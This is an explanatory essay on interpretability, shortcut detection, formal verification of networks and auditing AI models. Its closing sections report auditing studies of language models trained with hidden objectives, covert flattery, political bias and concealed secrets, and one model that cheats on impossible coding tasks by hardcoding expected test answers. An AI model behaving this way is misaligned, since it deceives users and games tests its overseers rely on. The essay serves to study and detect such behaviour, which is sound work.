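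An investigator who has only the archive of stranded dolphins can still look inside the network and see a component that counts as much towards "dolphin" as the shape does but has not fired on any of the archive's photos. This suggests that the archive is missing something. To find out what the component responds to, the investigator needs some blue photos, but they don't have to show dolphins. Holiday pictures of swimming pools might be enough.

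Looking inside the network for a component that responds to blue water has an advantage over explaining the archive one photo at a time, but only if the network has a separate component for blue and the weights are a good guide to what matters. Neither condition is certain to hold in a trained network.

### Shortcuts that researchers found inside vision models

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues mapped what one layer represents in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

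1. They ran one million training photos through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each.
2. They arranged the million sets of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. They laid a grid over the map and averaged the activations in each cell.
4. They drew each average using *feature visualisation*, which adjusts a picture little by little until the network responds to it in the desired way.
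5. They used gradients to estimate which classes each cell supported.

One region of the map showed lakes and oceans. Its cells supported classes such as "starfish", "sea lion" and "stingray", although the drawings contained no animals. An investigator who saw this would have good reason to test the network on images of empty sea.

The best-known finding came from comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark". One of the drawings on the shark side looked like a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photo of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball, to "baseball". They tried ten such patches, for various pairs of classes, on 1,000 photos each. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time, or half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each photo.

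Carter (2019), announcing the work for Google, called the baseball a sign of a shortcut. By the definition used here it is more of a mix-up, because baseballs don't predict sharks in the training data. The network seems to use the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. The method also suggested that noodles help the network tell a wok from a frying pan, which is closer to the dolphin example, though the noodle patch was less effective. In both cases the map revealed the fault before anyone knew to look for it, and I doubt that many people testing a whale classifier from outside would have tried a baseball.

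The researchers acknowledge that the map can show only what occurs in the photos used to make it. But a computer can sample far more photos than a person could review by reading explanations. If 1 photo in 1,000 had the trigger colour, about 1,000 of the map's million photos would contain it, so the colour would have a good chance of appearing somewhere on the map.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut based on background colour. They trained a simple classifier to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from the output of a version of CLIP made for photos of skin lesions. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split that output into features, and gradients to measure how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answer. Two of the most influential features responded to red or pink in the background, which made the classifier less likely to predict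 melanoma.

They then tested this from outside the model by making the photos redder. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Adding random variation along the red feature during training reduced the drop on melanomas from about 21 percentage points to about 5, so the internal feature helped to correct the shortcut as well as to find it.

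A person still had to recognise that red backgrounds were irrelevant. Fel and colleagues used a language model for this step, in a study of X-rays from patients with and without a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with the condition had a drain and no other patient did. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. Claude Opus 5.5 then described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10 for how unrelated it was to the disease.

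With a prompt specifically about tubes and drains, 24 features scored at least 8. With a more general prompt about anything that wasn't evidence of a collapsed lung, 38 did. These included features for drains, heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and black borders. The result is encouraging for finding unknown shortcuts, since the prompt hadn't mentioned borders. However, the general prompt included an instruction to look for medical equipment, so the model had some guidance.

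The researchers used the chosen features to train a classifier that relied on them less. Ordinary training gave 33.3% accuracy in the worst group, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Several versions of the correction matched or beat the balanced result, but each group had only 25 test images, so one image changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. The method also depends on sampled inputs in a less obvious way. The language model didn't see any drain labels, but the researchers turned its chosen features into a correction using 600 images from a set they had balanced with such labels. That set contained images of drains without the disease, the equivalent of blue water without a dolphin.

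### Reading connections without any photos

All three studies start from activations on particular images. If premise 4 is right, researchers should be able to learn about a network from its weights alone. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) came close to testing this. It used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce part of a network's computation from one layer to the next. A trained transcoder has fixed weights that give the strength of the connection between any two features, whatever the input.

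These raw weights were a rather poor guide, because some features with strong connections almost never fire together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by how often the two features fire together on a dataset. To compare the ways of ranking features, they disabled the ten features that each method ranked highest for a class and measured the network's accuracy on that class, averaged over 50 classes, with a larger drop indicating a better ranking.

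| Network | Nothing disabled | Random features | Raw weights | Firing together | Weights × firing together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 48% | 50% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 62% |
| Trained on labels | 70% | 66% | 60% | 62% | 44% |

The raw weights are informative, since disabling the features they rank highest hurts the network more than disabling random ones. But the combined ranking, which depends on sampled photos, is much better for two of the three networks. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues similarly found that, in CLIP, estimating a feature's effect from its direction alone was less accurate than calculating it for each photo.

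Chen and colleagues also used their method to look for shortcuts automatically. The method flags a feature if the network relies on it for a class but the feature rarely fires on photos of that class. For one network, it flagged graffiti as a cue for freight cars and bird feeders as a cue for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had also found.

This rule would fail on the dolphin classifier. Blue water appears in 96% of the dolphin photos, so the method would class it as a legitimate cue, alongside fins. The trigger colour is rare enough to count as suspicious, but multiplying its weight by how often it fires would make it look unimportant beside the dolphin's shape.

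The method did better at correcting a known shortcut. On Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues disabled the features that mattered on only one of the two backgrounds. A CLIP-based classifier's accuracy rose from 48% to 71% on waterbirds on land and fell slightly, from 98% to 95%, on landbirds on land. Disabling random features instead reduced accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%, so the choice of features mattered. But the researchers had to know that the background was the problem in order to choose the right ones.

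### Names that change with the dataset

The name "blue water" describes the photos that the investigator happened to look at. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly naming a component from such examples can go wrong. They looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model. In a collection from Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a bag.

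The researchers then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons using four collections of text. Two people looked at the ten sentences that activated each neuron most, and in 80% of cases both found a pattern. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the layer seemed just as meaningful, with patterns in 82% of cases. For random sets of sentences, the figure was 14%. Finding a pattern that can be convincingly named is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a direction as a unit.

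Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the fact that BERT puts similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the sentences at the edge differ from one collection to the next. Image networks may not have this problem to the same degree, but an investigator could easily make the same mistake with them. In a collection of sea photos, a feature for the colour blue and a feature for open water would have the same top examples. An investigator who settled on "open water" would not think to check whether the feature also responds to a cat in front of a blue wall.

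They advise naming features using several datasets, which helps but still relies on sampling. Intervening on a feature is a better approach because it doesn't depend on the feature's name. If switching on a feature makes the classifier call a cat a dolphin, the feature affects the output whether it stands for water, blueness or something nobody has a word for. The investigator then knows there is a fault but still has to find out which photos trigger it.

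### Circuits that fit equally well

Even a complete circuit may not be the only one that accounts for the behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate circuit in some very small networks. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

One example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to answer 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several parts of the network, called circuits, give the right answer on all four possible inputs by themselves, and many of them are not contained in one another. Neither adding noise to the inputs nor using larger inputs, such as 10 in place of 1, settles which of the best two circuits is the right explanation. Changing the neurons inside the candidate circuits favours one of them, but only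 slightly. A bigger problem is that pushing the neurons outside a circuit to extreme values also changes the network's answer, although the circuit is supposed to be a full explanation without them.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) replies in part that structurally different circuits can carry out the same computation. If two circuits lead from blue water to "dolphin", it hardly matters which one the investigator finds, as long as they don't assume that disabling it removes the fault.

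The more serious problem arises when circuits give the same answers on the photos tested but different answers elsewhere. Researchers usually find a circuit by removing components and keeping those whose removal changes the answers. Suppose the investigator does this with photos that contain no blue. Since $h_b$ is 0 on all of them, removing it changes nothing, so the investigator discards it. The remaining circuit is the shape rule, which matches the classifier on all 510 such photos in the collection. The investigator therefore reaches the same wrong conclusion as someone who ran LIME on the archive, despite having looked inside the network.

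In real models too, replacing the images that represent a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026). But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found alternative circuits in real models less often for high-confidence predictions. Toy networks may therefore exaggerate the ambiguity in clear-cut cases.

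### What "switching off" means

Interventions are the main reply to most of these objections, but they share a weakness with occlusion. To remove a feature, the investigator has to replace it with some value, just as occlusion has to cover a patch of the photo with something. Common choices are zero, the feature's average over a dataset, and its value on another randomly chosen input.

On the survey plane's photos of open sea, these choices give opposite results. Every photo is blue, so $h_b$ is 1 on each of them and its average is also 1. Replacing $h_b$ with its average or its value on another photo therefore changes nothing, which would suggest that the component is irrelevant even though it determines every answer. Setting it to zero stops the classifier from answering "dolphin" on the 950 photos that don't contain a dolphin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports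 this kind of conflict in practice, where setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

An intervention can also push the network into a state that no real photo would produce. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing activations along a chosen direction can alter the output through a route the network doesn't normally use, which they called an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would consider good. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method.

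The dispute matters less for finding shortcuts, because the investigator can check the result on an actual picture. The baseball and the reddened skin photos are convincing for this reason. Each idea came from looking inside the network, but confirming it required only inputs and outputs.

### Drawing what a feature responds to

Feature visualisation seems to let an investigator name a feature without any photos. A computer constructs a picture to activate the feature as much as possible, so the investigator doesn't have to search a collection for one.

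Looking inside the network could be especially useful for the rare trigger, where a search from outside can't use the classifier's score to tell whether it is getting closer. A neuron typically adds up its inputs and fires only if the total is high enough. The investigator can read that total even when it is too low for the neuron to fire, and adjust the colour to raise it. If the network detects the trigger in this way, the search might find a colour that appears in none of the investigator's photos.

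Feature visualisations can mislead, however. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled natural photos. This is possible because a network can process synthetic images differently from real ones, and they found that ordinary networks also process visualisations quite differently from natural images. An investigator who relied on the visualisations alone might therefore see a dolphin when the feature actually responds to a colour.

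Testing the classifier from outside would catch some of these mistakes. If the search suggests orange, the investigator can run the classifier on an image of a cat against an orange background. But if the drawing shows a dolphin, a photo of a dolphin will activate "dolphin" as expected, and the investigator may never learn that the feature responds to anything else.

### A trigger with no feature of its own

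All of this assumes that the trigger appears in the list of features. A sparse autoencoder has a limited dictionary and learns the features that most reduce its average error. Leaving out a feature that appears in a share *p* of photos with typical strength *a* adds roughly $pa^2$ to that error. If blue and the trigger colour are equally strong, leaving out blue adds 490 times as much error as leaving out the trigger colour. If the dictionary is too small for both, the trigger colour ends up in the remainder, $\varepsilon(x)$, which nobody inspects.

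A larger dictionary makes this less likely, but researchers often discard rare features afterwards. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 30,000 features and, to get meaningful statistics, analysed only the 17,455 that had fired at least 20 times. This suits their purpose but excludes 42% of the dictionary, though some of the excluded features may never fire on anything. Similarly, a feature for a colour that appears in a single photo would not be among the 120 that best separate dolphins from everything else, so a language model scoring those 120 would never score it.

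If the model has a feature for the trigger, interventions make it fairly easy to find. The investigator can use one photo of a cat and switch on each of the 30,000 features in turn, which takes 30,000 runs but no photos with the trigger colour. The investigator can then examine every feature that changes the answer to "dolphin".

The network might instead recognise the colour from a combination of common features, such as "dark", "reddish" and "uniform background", none of which would look suspicious alone. Testing every pair of features would take about 450 million runs, and every set of three about 4.5 trillion. Activation atlases have a related limitation, because they show averages of activations from real photos and so show little about what new combinations would do.

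### Which steps still need photos

How far white-box analysis escapes sampling therefore differs from step to step.

| Step | Photos needed for the mixed classifier | Photos needed for the rare-trigger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a dictionary of features | A general collection with some blue in it | A very large collection that includes the colour |
| Name the feature | Any photos with blue backgrounds | Photos with the trigger colour, or a reliable drawing |
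| Read its connection to "dolphin" | None, but the result is less accurate | None, but the result is less accurate |
| Switch it on | Any photo without a dolphin | Any photo without a dolphin |
| Switch it off and see a change | Blue water without a dolphin | The trigger colour without a dolphin |

Premise 4 is accurate enough to be useful for the mixed classifier. Almost any large photo collection contains blue, so the investigator doesn't need the particular photos that the stranding archive lacks. But black-box tools that draw replacements from such a collection have much the same advantage, and painting one background blue is simpler than either approach.

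Looking inside could help most with the rare-trigger classifier, because an investigator can activate a suspicious component without knowing what triggers it. However, the features are also least likely to be complete for this classifier. Even if the investigator finds the right component, activating it shows only how it affects the answer. Determining which of all possible photos would activate it would take a proof.

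## Proving when an internal component becomes active

In the last step of the dolphin comment, a researcher takes a circuit that activates on dolphins in water and uses formal verification to find every condition that activates it. An ordinary test shows how a model behaves on chosen inputs, while formal verification proves something about every input in a stated set, which is usually infinite. In the standard problem, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes it, a verifier receives a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs that would count as a fault. It must determine whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second.

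### A component that responds to blue

Many image networks consist largely of ReLU units. Each one adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose an investigator finds a unit that receives the average amounts of blue and red in a photo's background, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$\max(0,\ \text{blue}-\text{red}-0.2).$$

The unit is active when the expression after the comma is above 0, which means

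$$\text{blue} > \text{red}+0.2.$$

Blue can't exceed 1, so the unit can activate only when red is below 0.8. On a square chart with red along the bottom and blue up the side, the colours that activate the unit fill a triangle whose two shorter sides are 0.8 long. Its area is ½ × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, so 32% of all combinations of red and blue activate the unit.

We worked this out without using any photos. A thousand sampled photos might have suggested the same boundary, but they couldn't have ruled out an exception. The result also shows that "blue water" would be a poor name for the unit, because a purple wall with 0.5 red and 0.8 blue activates it too. No shade of grey, including black and white, activates it, because grey has equal amounts of red and blue.

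This is what the commenter hoped for, but the example was easy because the unit has only two inputs and we know what both mean. In a real network, many layers separate a component's inputs from the 150,528 values of a photo.

### The cost of an exact answer

If we know which ReLU units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard software can quickly check whether any input meets the conditions. But we don't know in advance which units will be active, and *n* units have up to 2^*n* activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

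Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, after finding flaws in an earlier proof. This puts it in a family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network, so that finding the right input solves the puzzle. The inputs have to act as "true" or "false", which the proof arranges with a few units that compute

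$$\max(0,\tfrac12-x)+\max(0,x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12.$$

This is 0 only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that the problem remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer, one output and three different weight values.

These results concern the worst case, and verifiers often do much better. In an annual competition, they answer questions about many networks within a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN:

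| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each question | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 numbers | 186 of 186 |
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Every allowed state, described by 2–6 numbers | 12 of 12 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One small photo, with every value changed by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
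| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | One photo, with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 units each. When researchers first verified them, some questions took days to settle, and the runs on others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. But on 60 harder questions about image classifiers, the winning tool settled only 38.

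The table also shows a trade-off between the size of a network and the range of inputs a proof covers. The proofs about VGG16 are local, covering only altered versions of a single photo. Only the control-system proofs cover a network's whole range of inputs, and those networks have at most six inputs. No proof in the table comes close to covering all photos for a network of VGG16's size.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these questions, had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" might have escaped notice. In another part of the competition, ACT lost points on seven of the eight questions where the property was false. Verifiers can have bugs, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.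 Rounding can also make a counterexample very close to a boundary appear on one computer but not on another.

### Finding every input that activates the component

Entrants in the competition have to determine whether a faulty input exists. Finding all the conditions that activate the circuit, as the commenter wanted, is harder. *PREMAP* (2024) defines the *preimage* of a set of outputs as all the inputs that lead to them. Calculating it exactly means dividing the inputs into regions where the network is linear, and there can be an enormous number of regions. The problem is #P-hard, meaning roughly that it is as hard as counting every solution to a logic puzzle instead of finding one. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) still treats an exact answer as infeasible in general.

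*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) instead calculates an inner region, where every input has the desired effect, or an outer region that contains all such inputs. For the blue unit, "red below 0.3 and blue above 0.6" is a valid inner region, and "red below 0.8 and blue above 0.2" is a valid outer one. The inner region covers 12% of the colours and the outer region covers 64%, while the unit actually responds to 32%. An investigator who wants to rule out unexpected triggers needs the outer region, because the unit could still respond to colours outside the inner one.

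*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) gives up certainty to make the problem manageable. The method uses decision trees to propose boxes of inputs that seem to have the desired effect, then tests random points in each box. If 2,995 points all pass, one can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of the box has the effect. The same calculation gave 2,995 photos for the rare trigger, and it has the same weakness here, because the sample can miss a small enough exception. The method may be useful for mapping a component's main behaviour, but it relies on sampling, which proof was attractive for avoiding.

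### How bounds lose precision

Verifiers save time by calculating bounds on each unit's output instead of trying every pattern. The blue unit's output lies between 0 and 0.8. Suppose a second unit computes max(0, red − blue), which lies between 0 and 1, and a later unit is active only if the two outputs add up to more than 1.1. The separate upper bounds add up to 1.8, so the verifier can't rule out that the later unit becomes active.

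The total never exceeds 1. The first unit is active only when there is more blue than red, and the second only when there is more red than blue, so they are never active together. The verifier can prove the bound by considering two cases. If there is at least as much blue as red, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 0.8. Otherwise, the first outputs 0 and the total is at most 1.

The best tools in the competition work much like this. They calculate linear bounds, which preserve some of the relationship between units, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. In a deep network, the looseness from one layer carries over to the next, so the verifier may need many splits. Each split can double the number of cases, so the running time can again grow exponentially.

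### What counts as a photo without a dolphin

An investigator would most like to prove that the classifier never answers "dolphin" on a photo without a dolphin. The answer "dolphin" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "a photo without a dolphin". If the investigator allows every possible image, the verifier might return a pattern of coloured noise that the classifier calls a dolphin, and the investigator would learn little from it about photos from a survey plane. A second network could judge whether an image contains a dolphin, but the proof would then rely on that network's judgements being correct.

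The competition has a similar problem with text. In one set of questions, each box is drawn around several versions of a sentence, which have been converted into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that a classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, but a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence.

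A generative model can define a more realistic set of pictures. In another part of the competition, five numbers control a generator that draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance. The questions cover small ranges of those numbers, and the best tools settled 20 of 21. But such a proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw. If a generator of sea photos never produces the rare trigger colour, a valid proof that the classifier is correct on all its pictures could still miss the fault.

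The investigator can also choose a narrow set that is easy to define, such as the earlier test images of one cat on plain backgrounds. A proof would cover every shade, however narrow the trigger's range. But a verifier isn't essential here, because a screen can show 256³ (about 16.8 million) colours, and running the classifier on all of them would prove the same claim from outside the model.

Asking when a component is active, rather than when the classifier is wrong, doesn't require a definition of a dolphin, so the verifier can consider all images. But its answer would be a set of regions defined by inequalities on 150,528 pixel values, and someone would still have to recognise those regions as "blue water".

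### Other routes to the answer

Even a complete account of one component may not explain the classifier. If the earlier toy network also had a component for the trigger colour, a perfect proof about $h_b$, the component for blue backgrounds, would not cover it. The investigator also has to show that nothing else in the network can produce the answer "dolphin" on its own.

Hadad and colleagues combine the search for circuits with this kind of proof. Their method gives the circuit and the full network the same input and uses a verifier to try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. One guarantee covers a whole neighbourhood around each chosen image, with the parts of the network outside the circuit fixed at constant values. Another covers only the chosen images but lets those outside parts take any values they could reach on a stated set of inputs.

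They tested both guarantees on small vision networks of the sort used in the competition. Of the circuits found by ordinary sampling, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the dataset, met the first guarantee. All the circuits found with the verifier met it, and they were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, for example, they had about 19 filters (groups of units that detect one pattern across an image) instead of 16. But each search took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, instead of less than a second. Searches for the second guarantee took up to 90 minutes on average.

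These results show that a circuit can match a network on sampled images but fail on nearly identical ones. They might not help the investigator with the stranding archive, because the blue component is also inactive on every image very close to a photo of sand. The verifier could certify a circuit without that component unless the stated set of images included blue backgrounds.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

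Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved claims about every possible input to some very small models. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

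The researchers found that the models pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. One circuit directs the attention and another does the copying. A third path carries information around the attention head, and although it hardly affects the answer, the proof still has to bound its influence. They used this explanation to construct progressively cheaper proofs:

| Proof | Knowledge of the model used | Accuracy proved | Operations needed |
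|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | None | 99.92% | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | The separate paths | 95.3% | 3.4 × 10^7 |
| Bound parts of the calculation separately | Most of the explanation | 70.2% | 2.1 × 10^6 |

The first proof treats the model as a black box. The second needs about four million times fewer operations, because the model's structure guarantees that if it is right on certain simpler inputs, it is also right on the original input. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second but proves much less. Some of the other proofs that need little computation guarantee an accuracy of less than 0.001%.

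Small errors are the main obstacle. Gross and colleagues found a simple and nearly exact approximation of the attention calculation. But when they approximated each part of the calculation separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the resulting bound useless. The errors don't combine that way in the real model, but proving this with little computation requires a short explanation of why they don't, and the researchers suspect that often none exists.

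A proved accuracy is an average, so it can miss a rare fault. A proof that the rare-trigger classifier gets at least 95.3% of the test photos right would be correct and still not reveal the fault. The same approach can prove other kinds of claim, but someone has to specify them.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a model's mechanism, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter when their simplified account of attention fitted the model more closely.

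### What a circuit adds

The competition's verifiers work on the whole network, so they don't need a circuit. An investigator who can define a suitable set of images could use a verifier to check whether the network classifies any of them as "dolphin". This is still a white-box method because the verifier uses the network's weights, but nobody has to interpret them.

A circuit can make the problem smaller. Twenty ReLU units have about a million patterns of activity, which a computer could check one by one. This helps only if the circuit's inputs have a clear meaning, like the amounts of red and blue in the example. Otherwise the proof must include all the earlier layers that produce them. A circuit can also suggest what to prove, for example by revealing a component that never fires on the stranding archive.

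### Whether interpretability should aim for proofs

Some researchers think interpretability should aim for proofs of this kind. They argue that the field has no agreed standard of success, and that a plausible explanation of a model may fail as soon as somebody changes the model. They want researchers to be able to trace a fault to a mechanism, change the mechanism, and prove that the change fixed the fault and broke nothing else. A claim such as "this component can't become active on these inputs" needs a proof, because no number of samples can establish it. These researchers limit the goal to stated sets of inputs and don't expect to prove that a large language model will never produce harmful output. They compare it with ordinary software, where engineers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely, even though nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash.

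In the forum discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argues that researchers should concentrate on work that is useful immediately, partly because a field is healthier when people can evaluate its results in simple ways. A proof is simple to evaluate, since a verifier either finds one or doesn't. It is less useful immediately, because painting a background blue would already expose the mixed classifier's fault.

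*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, another forum post, argues that researchers had found too few interesting circuits in language models and couldn't agree on what a feature was. If so, a verifier would have little to prove things about. The author also cared more about questions such as what a model's goals are, and "goal" is even harder to define formally than "dolphin". The complaint about too few circuits applies less to image classifiers, where researchers have found features that respond to background colour and affect a diagnosis. But the proofs so far cover much smaller networks or sets of images than an investigator would need to approve a dolphin classifier for use at sea.

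## Choosing between black-box and white-box tools

Nobody can yet prove how a large image classifier will behave on every photo a survey plane might take, so an investigator deciding whether to approve the dolphin classifier must choose among weaker tools. According to the dolphin argument, claims about how a model behaves everywhere require white-box tools. If that is right, auditors who can look inside a model should find faults that auditors who see only its outputs miss. Several groups have tested this since 2025, mostly on language models in which they had planted a fault, and auditors who used only outputs have often done as well or better.

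### The case for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument for more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading commercial models could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues object that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. And unless the auditor makes assumptions about the model, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about its behaviour in general.

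They think a model's internals could provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor can compare the model's answers to users who say they are liberal and users who say they are conservative, but this covers only the conversations the auditor tries. If no classifier could use the model's activations to tell the two groups apart, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to either.

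We can try the same approach on the dolphin classifier. If nobody can train a probe to detect a blue background from the last hidden layer, the answer can hardly depend on blue, because the network computes the answer from that layer. As before, the probe needs photos in which blue backgrounds and dolphins occur independently. A bad probe may also fail even when the layer encodes the background colour. To rule out the rare trigger this way, the auditor would need photos containing the trigger colour, which nobody knows to look for.

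Casper and colleagues also point out that gradients make it much easier to find images that a vision model gets wrong, because they show which way to change each pixel. They are less helpful for finding shortcuts, because very subtle changes can fool many image networks. A gradient search could probably alter a photo of a cat so that the network labelled it "dolphin", whether or not the network relied on blue water.

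Their other proposal may be the most useful one here. They want auditors to have *outside-the-box* access, which covers the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Suppose the dolphin classifier's training photos have the same mix as the 1,000 test photos. An auditor who sorted them by background would find dolphins in 98% of the blue photos (480 of 490 in the test set) and 4% of the others (20 of 510). This check needs no explanation tool, and it would show that a shortcut was available during training, though not that the model learned it.

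These are arguments about what access makes possible. It takes an experiment to find out whether auditors who have the access actually find more.

### Auditing games

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of people to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That count doesn't show which tools made the difference, and people who already know the answer can't play again. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with language-model agents. They found that interpretability tools, which are a form of white-box access, and a search of the training data, which is outside-the-box access, were key to winning.

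A single model is a narrow basis for comparing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and rarely admitted to it. An agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results, averaged over 16 attempts per model:

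| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has started, with prompts from a helper model | Outputs | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | Outputs | 34.5–35.0% |
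| Pushing the activations towards honest answers | Internals | 22.3% |

The best three tools were all black-box, but they worked only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. The second model helped partly by getting the tools used, since without it the agent never tried plain text in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The rest of the benefit presumably came from the variety of the prompts. If so, the agent's main problem was that it tried too few kinds of input, which is premise 3 of the dolphin argument, and more inputs solved much of the problem.

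On the easiest group of models, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Of the planted behaviours, the one most like the mixed classifier's was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while behaving normally with everyone else. Chatting with the models rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent used a tool that had a model write messages from users, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

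A black-box tool found a context-dependent rule that the white-box tools missed, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the dolphin argument. The same method won't work on the dolphin classifier, because an image classifier doesn't generate its own inputs. The nearest equivalent is to search for pictures with a high "dolphin" score, but this may turn up only ordinary pictures of dolphins.

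The white-box results also depend on how well the agent used what it was given. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions. A better investigator might have followed the clue. Extra access could also do harm. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. The scoring was lenient for every tool, because an agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. An investigator would have to test all ten guesses before approving or rejecting a model.

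### Secrets and censored answers

Black-box tools also did best in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models to use a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender without revealing it. A smaller model then had to guess this information. When the researchers asked for the secret outright, writing the start of the trained model's reply led to the right guess more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. Almost nothing worked well for the secret word.

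Tools that read the model's activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret is often absent from the activations. Reading the dolphin classifier's component for blue has the same limitation, because that component is inactive on every photo of a stranded animal.

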